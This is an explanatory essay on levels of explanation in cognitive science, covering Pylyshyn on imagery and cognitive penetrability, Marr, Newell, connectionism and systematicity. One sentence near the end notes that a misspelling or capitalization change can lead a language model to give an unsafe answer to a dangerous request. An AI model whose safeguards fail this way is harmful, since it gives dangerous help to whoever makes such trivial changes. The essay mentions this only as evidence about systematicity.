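To test this, Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon used versions of the task in which participants still imagined the map but did not have to imagine moving across it. In one, participants imagined a light going out at one landmark and another coming on at the same moment elsewhere, and pressed a button when they could "see" the new light. In another, they judged the compass direction from one landmark to another. Response time did not increase with distance in either version. Pylyshyn concluded in 1981 that scanning is cognitively penetrable, because the results changed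 in a way that made sense given people's beliefs and goals.

These experiments show that people don't have to scan the space between two landmarks in an image. They are weaker evidence against the claim that, when people do scan it, the medium of the image determines how long they take. Distance also had no effect on the times of Kosslyn's participants when they didn't need to scan. Stronger evidence for Pylyshyn would come from people who scanned an image but, because of some belief, took less time to cover longer distances.

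Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker (1982) instead left scanning out of the instructions. They showed participants a few dots, removed them, and then showed an arrow. Participants had to say whether the arrow pointed to a place where a dot had been. They took longer when the arrow was farther from that place, although nobody had asked them to imagine anything moving. This counts against the simplest version of Pylyshyn's explanation, in which people only act out what the instructions describe. Pylyshyn attributed results of this kind to distances on the screen, not in an image, because participants looking at the screen can move their attention across it to the remembered place.

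Other evidence supports his view that people imagine events according to their beliefs. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn reports unpublished studies by Ian Howard, who dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through one of several holes. People timed their attempts as if the rings fell at a constant speed and heavier rings fell faster. Real rings accelerate as they fall, at a rate that doesn't depend on their weight. An imagined ball that obeyed these mistaken rules would be following the imaginer's beliefs about falling. Pylyshyn also pointed out, in *What has language to do with perception?* (1978), that the speed at which people rotate an imagined shape depends on the figure and the task, and inferred that rotation isn't a basic operation.

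Pylyshyn proposed that thinking in images uses the same kind of representation as other thinking and differs only in being about how things look. He called this a "null hypothesis" and admitted that he didn't really believe it, but he thought that nobody had yet said clearly how images differ. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge does not fully explain the findings, that evidence about the brain is crucial, and that it was unclear what sort of theory Pylyshyn was defending. Pylyshyn later denied that patterns of activity in the visual cortex preserve properties such as the size of an imagined object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, most people, including most experts, probably still accept some form of picture theory.

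### Illusions and early vision

In the late 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Jerome Bruner and others argued that what we see depends on what we want and expect. Poor children overestimated the size of coins more than richer children did. People needed a much longer look to recognize an anomalous playing card, such as a black ace of hearts, than a normal one. Bruner concluded that seeing is a kind of problem solving, with no sharp line between perception and thought.

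Pylyshyn accepted that vision as a whole is penetrable, but in 1999 he claimed that an important part of it is not. This part, which he called early vision after Marr, computes such things as the shapes and depths of visible surfaces. He held that beliefs and goals can influence what we see in only two places:

- Before early vision starts, they can direct attention to a location or to certain properties.
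- After it finishes, they help us to recognize what we are looking at. Judging that a woman across the street is Ms Jones may depend on anything we know about her, including where she ought to be at that hour.

Both could contribute to Bruner's results. Someone who expects normal cards may see the black ace clearly and still take longer to identify it.

Visual illusions provide Pylyshyn's simplest evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. The Ames room is a distorted room that looks rectangular from one spot, so a person in one corner seems much bigger than a person in another. Even someone who built the room sees it this way. In both cases, a relevant belief that the person is sure of doesn't change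 how things look.

The visual system can nevertheless seem intelligent. It usually interprets ambiguous images correctly, as if it knew that surfaces are mostly smooth. Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that such assumptions are built into the visual system, as Marr's rules for matching images are. We could use a belief that surfaces are smooth in any kind of reasoning, and we could give it up. By contrast, the visual system uses the built-in assumption for only one task, and keeps applying it even in a laboratory where the viewer knows that it is false.

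The illusions show that some knowledge fails to change appearances, but one clear case of penetration would refute the general claim that early vision is impenetrable. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a case. In *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, Stokes and Bergeron define a perceptual experience as penetrated if it causally depends on a cognitive state through an internal, mental link, even if the change isn't coherent with the belief. If worry made colours look duller by some internal route, that would be penetration on their definition, but not on Pylyshyn's unless the dullness followed logically from what the person was worried about. Stokes and Bergeron also point out that visual experience could be penetrable even if early vision is not, because experience depends on later stages too.

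### Six ways to be misled

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, defended a broader claim than Pylyshyn's. They argued that none of the hundreds of reported effects of beliefs, desires and emotions on seeing was convincing, and listed six pitfalls in the research:

- *Looking only for confirmation.* Researchers often test where an effect should appear but not where it should disappear. In one study, people who had recalled a bad deed rated the room as darker. Firestone and Scholl replaced the rating scale with patches of grey. If everything looked darker, so would the patches, and the two changes should cancel out. The effect remained, so it can't have been an effect on how things looked.
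- *Confusing perception with judgement.* People may see the same thing and draw a different conclusion from it.
- *Demand and response bias.* Participants may guess what the experimenter wants. People who wore a heavy backpack rated hills as steeper, but in a later study Frank Durgin and colleagues told them that it held equipment for recording their muscles, and the effect vanished.
- *Low-level differences.* Two pictures may differ in brightness or contrast as well as in meaning.
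- *Shifts of attention.* People may simply be attending to different places or properties.
- *Memory and recognition.* Knowledge may help people to recall or identify something without changing how it looks.

These pitfalls overlap with the alternative explanations that Stokes and Bergeron discuss, which appeal to memory, attention, judgement and changes within perception. Stokes and Bergeron accept that a case isn't penetration if one of these explanations fits it, but they think that some cases can't be explained this way. So settling the dispute requires checking each case against the list.

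Memory for colour is a much-discussed case. John Delk and Samuel Fillenbaum (1965) cut shapes from the same orange-red material and asked people to adjust a background until each shape blended into it. People chose a redder background for hearts and apples than for shapes with no usual colour. This looks like penetration in Pylyshyn's sense, because a belief that hearts are red is a reason to take an orange heart to be redder than it is. But the effect might instead come from an association between the shape and red within the visual system. J. J. Valenti and Firestone (2019) tested whether such objects look different by asking people to find the odd colour out of three. If a grey banana looks yellowish, people should make predictable mistakes when comparing it with other objects, but their choices did not fit this prediction.

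### Attention and newer evidence

Attention is the most serious difficulty for Pylyshyn's 1999 account, because he claimed that it acts only before or after early vision. *Cognitive Penetration and Attention* (2017) quotes a review by the vision scientist Marisa Carrasco, who concluded from 25 years of research that attention modulates early vision itself. Attention affects how well people detect contrast and fine detail, even when their eyes stay still. Pylyshyn had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that a stage of computation need not correspond to a particular brain area, but behavioural and neural evidence have since come to agree more closely.

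The paper gives up the claim about timing and defends impenetrability in another way. It represents the effect of attention as

*f*(*s*, *a*) = *p*,

where *s* is the signal from the senses, *a* is a setting that says how much weight to give to each part of the signal, and *p* is the resulting perception. Beliefs and goals can affect *a*. But a decision to attend to the left is no evidence about what is there, any more than turning on a light is evidence that the room contains a red chair. The relation between *a* and *p* is therefore not semantically coherent.

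A harder case for this defence is someone who needs a red object, believes there is one on the left, attends to the left and sees red. The belief and the perception match, but the visual system has used only the setting of attention, not the belief that led to it. If the object were blue, the same belief would lead the person to attend to the same place and see blue.

This defence is enough for Pylyshyn's theory of architecture, because the function *f* stays the same while the setting varies. It also weakens impenetrability to the claim that thoughts don't serve as premises for what we see, which allows them to affect vision at any stage.

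Later experiments challenge this narrower claim. Christoph Teufel, Steven Dakin and Paul Fletcher (2018) used black-and-white images that look like meaningless patches until the viewer has seen the photograph they were made from. Once people could see the object, they perceived edges more accurately, but only edges that fitted it. The researchers argued that attention couldn't explain this. Pylyshyn could reply that the photograph gives the viewer a visual memory, so the influence may arise entirely within the visual system.

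Jason Samaha, Bastien Boutonnet, Bradley Postle and colleagues (2018) used words, which makes that reply harder to make. They told people what similar images showed, and people then became better at judging whether two images matched. The labelled images also produced a larger electrical response in the brain at an early stage of visual processing, about a tenth of a second after they appeared. A word such as "camel" conveys knowledge, so the influence does seem to start outside vision. It is less clear that the improvement is coherent in Pylyshyn's sense. Knowing that a picture shows a camel is a reason to see a hump in it, but not in itself a reason to judge that two pictures are the same. The word might help by telling people which patches to attend to.

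## How the three frameworks line up and differ

Cognitive scientists often treat Marr's, Newell's and Pylyshyn's levels as one scheme under different names. John Anderson lined them up in this way in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), next to levels of his own. McClamrock equated Marr's levels with Pylyshyn's, and also with the "content, form, and medium" of a 1979 textbook. Varma matches all four authors:

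| | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | computational | knowledge | semantic | rational |
| Middle | algorithmic | symbol | symbolic | algorithm |
| Bottom | implementational | device | physical or biological | biological |

Each entry in the top row leaves open how the system does what it does, so many different systems can share one top-level description. Marr and Newell also both compared their top levels with Chomsky's account of what speakers know about their language. Marr regarded Chomsky's grammar as a computational theory, while Newell described knowledge as a "competence-like notion" and quoted Chomsky's remark that he had used the term "competence" in place of "knowledge".

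Anderson's rational level makes the alignment look especially natural because it combines the goals in Newell's scheme with the environment in Marr's. Anderson worked out which behaviour would best serve people's goals in their environment.

The lowest levels line up less neatly. If Newell's device level matches Marr's implementational level, then Newell's circuit, logic-circuit and register-transfer levels have no counterpart in Marr. Varma also quotes another text in which Newell puts the bottom at the register-transfer level for computers and at some organization of neural circuits for brains.

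### One reach, three descriptions

When a woman reaches for her cup, Marr's top level would cover one task within this action, such as using the images in her two eyes to find the cup's distance. A theory at this level specifies which function solves the problem and explains why, given that surfaces are mostly smooth. The theory is the same whether she wants a drink or is clearing the table.

Newell would describe the woman as a whole. She wants tea, knows there is tea in the cup, and knows that reaching will get it. From this we can predict that she will reach, without explaining how she judges distance.

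Pylyshyn would pick out particular states, such as her belief that this cup is hers. That belief explains why she chose this cup over the one beside it, whether she recognized it or someone told her which to take.

Marr's explanation of why her visual system gets the distance right depends on a fact about the environment, that surfaces are mostly smooth. Newell's prediction depends only on what she believes, so it succeeds even if the cup is empty.

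Newell and Pylyshyn would explain differently why someone fails to put two facts together. Suppose she remembers that her cup has a chipped handle and sees that the cup on the left has one, but she is busy talking and picks up the cup on the right. On Newell's definition, she knew that the left-hand cup was hers, because that follows from the other things she knew. His prediction that she would pick it up fails, and he would turn to the symbol level to explain why. Pylyshyn can say that she had one belief about the chip and another about the left-hand cup, but had not yet concluded that the left-hand cup was hers. He can treat these as separate beliefs because he required each content to have its own physical code, whereas Newell denied that any physical structure is the agent's knowledge.

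Pylyshyn's semantic level is closer to the symbol level than Newell's knowledge level is. That makes it better at describing muddled thinking, but anyone who uses it has to make claims about what is inside the head.

### A place for the architecture

Marr dropped his separate level for mechanisms, but Pylyshyn needed a functional architecture to say when two systems run the same algorithm. Newell and colleagues build on Pylyshyn's discussion of the architecture, which they treat as the fixed structure within which thinking takes place.

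LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* adds an architectural level between Marr's lower two and applies all four levels to human memory. Researchers work at the computational level when they define mathematically what memorizing is, and at the algorithmic level when they use recall experiments to divide memory into a short-term and a long-term store. Implementational evidence for that division comes from Henry Molaison, who had deficits in some kinds of memory but not others after surgeons removed his hippocampus to treat his epilepsy.

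The architectural question is which codes and basic operations each memory store uses. Richard Conrad found in 1964 that people who read a list of letters and then write it down from memory tend to confuse letters that sound alike, such as B and V. He concluded that short-term memory uses a code based on sound.

In Marr's scheme, this finding would answer the algorithmic question of how the system represents its input. Pylyshyn would also ask whether the code is cognitively penetrable. If people can change it when they have a reason to, using sounds is a strategy and not part of the architecture. Marr's three questions do not require this distinction, which matters more for a theory of the whole mind than for a theory of one visual process.

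Cooper and Peebles (2015) argue that cognitive architectures can connect Marr's levels if they specify the functions of their components abstractly and are linked to the brain. On this view, an architecture does not add a fourth level to Marr's three.

### Kinds of question and parts of nature

Kersten, West and Brook, in *Leveling the Field*, compare accounts of levels on two scales. The first is whether the levels consist of descriptions and theories or of things in the world. The second is whether the account is meant to guide research or to describe how cognition is organized. They place Marr's account at the first end of both scales and Newell's at the second. Pylyshyn's is in between, because his levels consist of vocabularies but he uses them to make claims about how the mind is organized.

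They use these scales to answer an objection from Patricia Churchland, Christof Koch and Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 1990 that Marr's three levels fit the nervous system poorly because the brain has many levels of organization, from molecules to whole systems. Kersten and colleagues reply that Marr's levels were never meant to match parts of the brain. LibreTexts adds that a researcher can ask Marr's questions at each of the brain's levels, and Young and West suggest the same for each of Newell's levels.

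This answers the complaint about the number of levels, but Marr's levels still involve claims about nature. The question "What does the retina compute?" is part of a research method, but an answer to it can be false. Even if we read Marr's levels as kinds of question, whether a brain state has content depends on the answers.

### Three justifications for content

The three authors also gave different reasons for describing a physical system in terms of content.

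| | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why ascribe content? | The function suits the task because the system's states correspond to things in the scene | The principle of rationality predicts the agent's actions from its knowledge and goals | Some regularities in behaviour can be stated only in terms of content |
| What has the content? | The states of one process | The agent as a whole | Particular states, each with a physical code |
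| Example | A cell in the stereo network stands for a surface at a certain depth | Maya knows that the bus will get her to the office | The passer-by believes that someone is hurt |
| What would count against it? | An equally good explanation of the fit that mentions only mathematics and correlations | New behaviour that the ascribed knowledge and goals don't predict | A law about symbols or physics that covers the same cases |
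| What does it leave unexplained? | What gives the system its task | Which of several combinations of knowledge and goals is the right one | What makes a code stand for one thing and not another |

The kind of content Marr's method justifies depends on how we read him. If Egan is right that talk of edges is just a gloss, Marr's method justifies only numerical content.

These reasons do not always apply together. A function can suit its task in a system too simple to need describing in terms of content, and a system can act as if it were rational without encoding its reasons internally. A thermostat, a chess program and a table of chess moves illustrate the differences.

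### A thermostat

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. Between those temperatures it leaves the heating as it is.

Marr's questions have sensible answers for a thermostat. The function takes the temperature and the current state of the heating and gives the next state. It has two thresholds because, with only one, the boiler would keep switching on and off whenever the room was near it. Inside, a metal strip bends as it warms, and how far it bends corresponds to the temperature of the room. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the strip warms, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. As with the calculator, the users supply the standard, so we can call this a mistake about the room only because the people who live there want it warm.

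On Newell's definition, the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at about 20 degrees and knows whether the room is too cold. The principle of rationality predicts when it will switch. But we could equally say that its goal is to keep its own strip from bending too far either way. A thermostat has one input and one pair of actions, and in ordinary use both ascriptions predict the same switching. With Garfield, a plate of lasagna across the room could show whether he is hungry or afraid of exploding refrigerators. Newell allowed that agents with finite knowledge are possible, but thought they would be "extraordinarily limited". Ascribing knowledge to a thermostat does no harm, but it adds nothing to a description of its two thresholds.

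Pylyshyn rejected ascribing content to a thermostat because a physical vocabulary captures all the regularities in its behaviour. A description of the metal strip in one thermostat doesn't cover the electronic sensor in another, but "turns on the heating below 19 degrees" covers both, and temperature is a term in physics. No physical term covers the various sights and sounds that tell a passer-by that someone is hurt. For the thermostat, Pylyshyn's test is the most useful of the three because it gives a reason not to ascribe content.

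### A chess program

A simple chess program considers each of its possible moves and the replies to it. It scores the resulting positions, for instance by counting a pawn as 1 and a knight as 3. Suppose it can take a pawn, but one reply would then win its knight. The worst result of taking the pawn is 1 − 3 = −2. If it makes a quiet move instead, the worst result is 0, so it makes the quiet move.

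Marr's top level suits this case well. The rules of chess explain why the program should judge each move by its worst result. The opponent chooses the reply, and what is good for one player is bad for the other. The rules of buying and selling explain in the same way why a cash register adds. But the explanation would not change if we kept the rules and renamed the pieces as ships and the board as a harbour. The fit between function and task therefore shows what role the program's codes play in a game with this structure, but not whether they are about knights or ships.

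At the knowledge level, the chess program knows the rules and the position and has the goal of winning. A chess player can use this to predict that it will take an undefended queen. Such predictions get less accurate as the consequences of a move get more distant. If the program looks only four moves ahead, it may take a pawn and lose the game on the tenth move because of it. By Newell's definition, the program knew that taking the pawn would lose, so we have to look at its search to explain the mistake.

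Pylyshyn's test gives a less obvious answer. It supports describing chess programs as representing the game, because we need to talk about chess to state what programs with different codes have in common. One program may store the board as 64 numbers, one for each square, and another as a list of pieces with their positions, but both will usually move a queen that is under attack. An account of search and scoring covers everything a single program does, so we don't seem to need to mention queens or threats until we compare programs. The test gives much less support to saying that programs want to win as people do. A parent may decide to lose to a small child, and will change her mind if she learns that the child hates being humoured. A program of this kind has no states that such reasons could affect.

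### A table that plays the same moves

A hypothetical machine contains a list of every legal chess position, each paired with the move the program would make. It finds the current position in the list and plays the move beside it. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a computer that worked out a billion moves a second would take more than 10²⁸ years to fill the list. Nobody could build such a machine, but it is a useful test because it plays exactly like the program. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about a machine that passes for an intelligent speaker by looking up stored replies. He concluded that it would have no intelligence of its own.

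If Marr's top level covers only the function and why it suits the game, it does not distinguish the table from the program. Shagrir's reading of Marr does, because the program's step of picking the worst reply corresponds to the fact that the opponent chooses, and nothing in the table corresponds to that fact. The table's moves are good because the program that filled it was good. On this reading, the table's entries can stand for positions and moves, but it has no states that stand for threats or the opponent's replies.

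By Newell's definition, both machines have the same knowledge, since the definition depends only on behaviour. He could hardly object, because he pictured an intelligent agent's knowledge as a giant table, though an infinite one. The chess table is finite because it covers only one goal. Suppose we can make the program play for a draw by changing one item in its memory. The table would need another 5 × 10⁴⁴ entries to do the same. If the observer includes this change of goal in the comparison, the program has knowledge that the table lacks. If both machines only ever play to win, Newell has to say that they have the same knowledge but access it differently.

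Pylyshyn would say that the two machines are only weakly equivalent, because the program takes longer when there are more moves to consider and the table, if it uses something like hash coding, does not. But his argument from lost generalizations gives the wrong result here, if content is supposed to explain how a system works. The table usually moves its queen when the queen is under attack. At the symbol level this is just an enormous number of separate entries, and we have no short way to describe what they have in common without mentioning queens and attacks. The program's search procedure at least gives a compact account of the same moves, so a vocabulary of content seems more necessary for the table than for the program.

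Pylyshyn can avoid it by using his other requirement, that a difference in content come with a physical difference that makes the system behave as it does. The table has a code for each whole position, but no code for "the queen is under attack" that plays a part in choosing moves. So the lost generalization alone does not justify attributing content. It shows that a pattern exists, but we need to look inside the system to find out whether its own states produce it. In this case the pattern comes from the program that filled the table.

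### Grain and context

Some of these mismatches come from a confusion that McClamrock found in both Marr's and Pylyshyn's levels. He argued that their step from the top level to the middle combines two different changes.

A move between levels of description can change the grain or the context. When we change the grain, we divide an operation into smaller ones. For example, we can divide adding two numerals into adding the digits in each column and carrying. When we change the context, we stop describing a part by its role in something larger and describe it by its own properties. For example, a valve in a carburettor is a choke if it is above the fuel jets and a throttle if it is below them. A description of the valve alone leaves out this role, although the valve is the same size in both descriptions.

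These changes need not happen together. In a computer's machine language, the same number may be an instruction at one point in a program and data at another. Assembly language replaces the numbers with short names that show which role each number has. It still has roughly one line for each instruction, so the context has changed but the grain has not.

The distinction explains why the step from numerals to numbers seemed so different from the steps below it. Describing the pattern 0010 as the number two relates it to something outside the machine, rather than grouping it into a larger part. McClamrock points out that Pylyshyn described the semantic level in this way, since its explanations refer to things that are "not an intrinsic part of their state description". Newell's hierarchy is mostly about grain, but his last step is an exception. An agent is the same symbol system described by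 its relation to its goals and surroundings, not a larger assembly of symbol systems. This may be why the knowledge level lacks so many features of the levels below.

McClamrock concluded that we can't know in advance how many levels of organization a mind has. A computer may run one program inside another, each with its own data structures and procedures, and it would be surprising if brains were limited to a single algorithmic level. Instead of three levels, he proposed three questions to ask at each level of organization: what its structures and processes are, what they contribute to the larger system, and what carries out their basic steps. Another program, rather than a physical mechanism, may carry out those steps.

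He used this to criticize a dispute from 1985. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had modeled memory with a network of simple units. Donald Broadbent replied that standard psychological theories were at the algorithmic level and the network only implemented them, while McClelland and Rumelhart held that their own model was at the algorithmic level. If there can be several algorithmic levels, both sides could be right. The network might carry out the basic steps of a theory like Broadbent's, but someone would still have to show that it does.

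### Bechtel's local levels

William Bechtel also thought that the debate about networks had relied on poor notions of levels. In *Levels of Description and Explanation in Cognitive Science* (1994), he proposed defining levels by the parts of a mechanism and how they work together. He argued that symbolic models borrowed their basic operations from a level that is too high, where people use language and logic, while network models borrowed theirs from one that is too low, where neurons affect each other. If there is a separate cognitive level, researchers still have to discover how it is organized.

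The origin of an idea is weak evidence against it, since a process inside the head might resemble what people do on paper. But the criticism shows that the common alignment of the three middle levels is a hypothesis. Newell and Pylyshyn assumed that a system of symbols lies between content and biology, while Marr's middle level requires only some representation and some procedure.

In his later work, as Kersten and colleagues describe it, Bechtel defined levels only within a single mechanism. Sodium and the cell membrane it crosses are at the same level because both are working parts of one mechanism. There is no general answer to whether a part of one mechanism is at a higher level than a part of another. Newell's hierarchy of transistors, gates, adders and processors fits this account, because each is a part of the next in the same machine. His time-scale bands only classify processes by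 speed, since two processes that both take a tenth of a second may belong to unrelated mechanisms.

Marr's levels can be treated as questions about what a system computes, why, and how, and we can ask them about the adder as well as about the whole processor. The adder computes sums, the processor needs those sums to work out totals and addresses, and the adder produces them column by column with gates. We can ask the same questions about a gate. Marr's levels are not levels in Bechtel's sense, because a function is not made of algorithms in the way that an adder is made of gates.

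If we can ask what something contributes to the larger system at every level of organization, then content doesn't belong only to the top level, a point that the common alignment hides. The same pattern in a register can stand for the number three when we describe the adder, and for three loaves of bread when we describe the shop's accounting program. Pylyshyn's two requirements, a regularity that we would otherwise miss and a physical code that helps produce it, can apply to either description.

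## Are the levels independent of one another?

Marr called his levels loosely coupled, Newell thought a level could be both autonomous and reducible, and Pylyshyn argued that lower-level vocabularies cannot state generalizations about content. Each was defending some independence between levels, but at least three claims go under that name:

- Priority: researchers can study a higher level before they know how the lower ones work.
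- Irreducibility: nobody can derive the things and laws of the higher level from those of the lower ones.
- Irrelevance: facts about the lower levels have no bearing on theories at the higher level.

An example from McClamrock shows that priority doesn't imply the other two. The programming language Lisp has an operation called car, which returns the first item on a list. Like Newell's add instruction, car is autonomous and reducible, since programmers can use it without knowing how the computer stores lists. But if the computer keeps them on a slow disk, a program that uses car a million times may be too slow to be useful. McClamrock thought it was hard to say exactly when we can safely ignore how the components work.

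Irreducibility doesn't make the lower levels irrelevant either. Even if we can't explain in physical terms why people who see an accident call for help, a stroke may leave a passer-by unable to dial.

### Broadbent's objection

The 1985 dispute about McClelland and Rumelhart's network model of memory concerned whether one level is irrelevant to another. The model stored all its memories in the same connections, and each experience slightly changed the strengths of many of them. Broadbent responded in *A question of levels* (1985). As Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) report in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, he granted that the brain probably stores memories this way, but he thought this was a fact about implementation and that psychology belongs at Marr's computational level. He also argued that a system with a separate place for each memory could compute anything their network could.

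Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out Marr's middle level, where psychologists do most of their work. (McClamrock instead reads Broadbent as putting the standard theories at that level.) Broadbent's argument showed at most that the two kinds of system were weakly equivalent, in Pylyshyn's term. Psychologists also measure how long people take, what they find hard and what errors they make, and these depend on the algorithm.

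They also gave examples of how facts about the brain can make an algorithm implausible. An algorithm is implausible if it has to store more separate events than the brain has synapses, or if it needs more than about one serial step per millisecond.

The two kinds of theory differed in how they explained memory. In John Morton's theory of 1969, each word we know has a logogen, a detector that collects evidence that the word is present. We recognize a word faster if we have come across it recently, because its logogen is still easier to trigger. But the benefit depends on whether we heard or read the word, and even on how it was printed, so the theory seemed to need several logogens for each word. In a network, a printed word might activate ten units, and the same word in another typeface might activate seven of those and three others. Connections that changed the first time would then give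 part of the benefit the second time. A network theorist does not have to decide how many logogens each word has, because the patterns for a word can partly overlap.

Other critics compared Morton's theory to a program in Pascal, a high-level programming language, and the network to the machine-level code that a compiler produces from it. If that is right, psychologists may as well use the simpler description. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two descriptions match exactly only because a compiler produced one from the other. Code written directly at the lower level may have no exact equivalent in Pascal. The brain wasn't compiled from a higher-level program, so we can't assume that it has an exact higher-level description.

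They preferred a comparison with physics that Paul Smolensky had suggested. Newton's mechanics gives almost the same predictions as quantum theory for everyday objects and is much easier to use, but it fails in some situations. They thought logogens were a similar approximation.

The reply defeats Broadbent's argument, because computing the same function doesn't make one theory an implementation of another. But nobody had worked out where the logogen model fails, as physicists had for Newton's mechanics. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that it would be hard to design experiments that distinguish their model from models that store each example separately.

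### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, thought that confusion about levels had obscured the real disagreement. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, agreed with them that mental states represent things. For both sides, a level is cognitive if the system's states at that level encode something about the world. Showing that the brain is a network at some lower level doesn't show that the mind is one at the cognitive level, because a network can implement a symbol system. For example, a unit that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes AND if it switches on when the total reaches 2, and OR if it switches on at 1. With these units and one for NOT, engineers could build a calculator's adder.

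Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine, their term for one that operates on structured symbols, writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the rule works however complicated P and Q are. The connectionist machine has one node for "A and B" and another for A, and activity in the first excites the second. The label we give the first node contains an "A", but the node itself has no part that stands for A. The network would do the same thing if we changed its labels, while the classical machine's behavior depends on the expressions on its tape. Spreading each node over many neurons doesn't solve the problem, because the separate neurons need not stand for anything.

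The difference matters because thought is systematic, meaning that people who can think one thing can also think related things. In an example from *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A classical machine builds both sentences from the same three parts. A network with one node per sentence could have either node without the other, like the speaker who learned the meanings of a hundred sentences separately.

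Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a connectionist network designed to process expressions with parts implements a classical system and is not a rival to it, and that any other connectionist network fails to explain why thought is systematic.

A classical machine need not be systematic either, which weakens the argument. A programmer could add a rule that accepts "dogs" only before "chase" and "cats" only after it. Having parts makes it easy for a system to recombine them, but the classical theorist still has to explain why people's rules are so general. Learning or evolution might explain this, but connectionists can appeal to these too.

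Even if the brain's networks implement symbols, facts about those networks could still be relevant to psychology. They could explain why some inferences are slow or why brain damage affects one ability and not another.

### Smolensky's level between symbols and neurons

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, placed connectionist networks at a subconceptual level, between the conceptual level of symbols and the neural level. He rejected the view that networks only show how a brain might run Lisp, and he also denied that they describe neurons. On his account, one symbol corresponds to many subsymbols, which are the activities of units that stand for finer features. A single operation on symbols, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to many small numerical operations on subsymbols.

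As a simplified example, suppose a network determines whether an animal can fly by giving feathers a weight of 2 and a beak a weight of 1, subtracting 1 if the animal is heavy and 2 if its wings are very small, and answering "yes" if the total is above 0. A robin scores 3 and a goose scores 2, so both get a "yes". A penguin scores 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, so it gets a "no". Someone who tested only robins and geese would say that the network follows the rule "birds fly", which describes those answers but isn't contained in the network.

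Smolensky called such weights soft constraints, because each can be outweighed, and thought that a system could satisfy soft constraints and still behave mostly as if it followed hard rules. The hard rules then describe its competence, and the constraints explain where its performance departs from them. We could add an exception for penguins to the rule, but a list of rules and exceptions might become very long, because thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. Thirty weights would deal with all of them.

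Smolensky also explained why scientists and lawmakers write knowledge down as rules. Different people have to be able to use the rules, check one another's conclusions and apply them without much experience. But these are needs of a group, so they give no reason to expect each person's knowledge to have the same form.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that subsymbols still represent things, so Smolensky's level is still a cognitive one. Classical theorists had long broken concepts and speech sounds into smaller features, and could use symbols for these features too. Their main concern was whether representations have meaningful parts that the system can recombine. Smolensky acknowledged that it was "far from clear" whether connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level thought. His level gives a reason to doubt that networks must either implement symbols or be irrelevant, but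 in 1988 he could not point to a network that reasoned as flexibly as a person.

### What modern networks add

By 2025, neural networks could write poems and computer programs, and image generators could draw a teddy bear riding a skateboard in Times Square. Griffiths and colleagues argue that such systems undermine the old inference that people must have symbols in their heads to combine ideas as they do. About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training data.

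Griffiths and colleagues think that new network designs alone did not solve the problem, since networks trained only on perfectly systematic data often fail to generalize systematically. Meta-learning seems to help. Researchers train a network on many small tasks, such as working out the rules of one invented language after another, so that it gets better at learning new ones. Networks trained this way reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes, which suggests that Fodor and Pylyshyn overestimated how systematic people are. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they know that the conclusion is true. Knowledge of the world also interferes with language models' judgements of logic.

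The models are still unsystematic in ways that people are not. A misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request.

Griffiths and colleagues propose using Marr's levels to settle the debate. A symbolic system such as a grammar can correctly describe the problem at the computational level, while the processes inside a person or a network only approximate that system. The grammar explains why most sentences are correct, and the processes explain the mistakes.

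This is a good reason not to infer symbols from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that the networks have none. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement symbolic systems, and say that researchers will have to look at their internal circuits to find out. They also point out that the networks showed these abilities only after training on language, code and mathematics, which symbolic systems had generated. So we can learn little from the results about how people came to have such systems.

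### How the levels constrain one another

Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski accepted that one algorithm can run on many machines, but denied that this lets us discover the brain's algorithm without studying the brain. Mechanists, philosophers who explain a system through its parts, their activities and their organization, also think that evidence about one level limits what can be true at another.

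This does not make any level redundant. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that each makes a separate contribution. *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, a Cambridge University Press book, similarly holds that knowing what task a nervous system has to perform can guide the search for its representations and algorithms, but that one perspective cannot supply the insights of another. Mechanists of this kind deny that the levels are irrelevant to one another, but they do not accept that everything reduces to neurons.

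Animals, for example, can locate a sound from the small difference in when it reaches each ear. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, by at most about 0.6 milliseconds if the ears are 20 centimetres apart. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibres of different lengths to a row of cells, each of which responds most when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 0.3 milliseconds early, the most active cell is the one whose signal takes 0.3 milliseconds longer to travel from the left ear than from the right. The position of that cell indicates the direction of the sound. The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow (2024), in *Cross Talk opposing view*, counts this as a success for starting with the computational problem, because Jeffress proposed the circuit long before anyone had experimental evidence for it.

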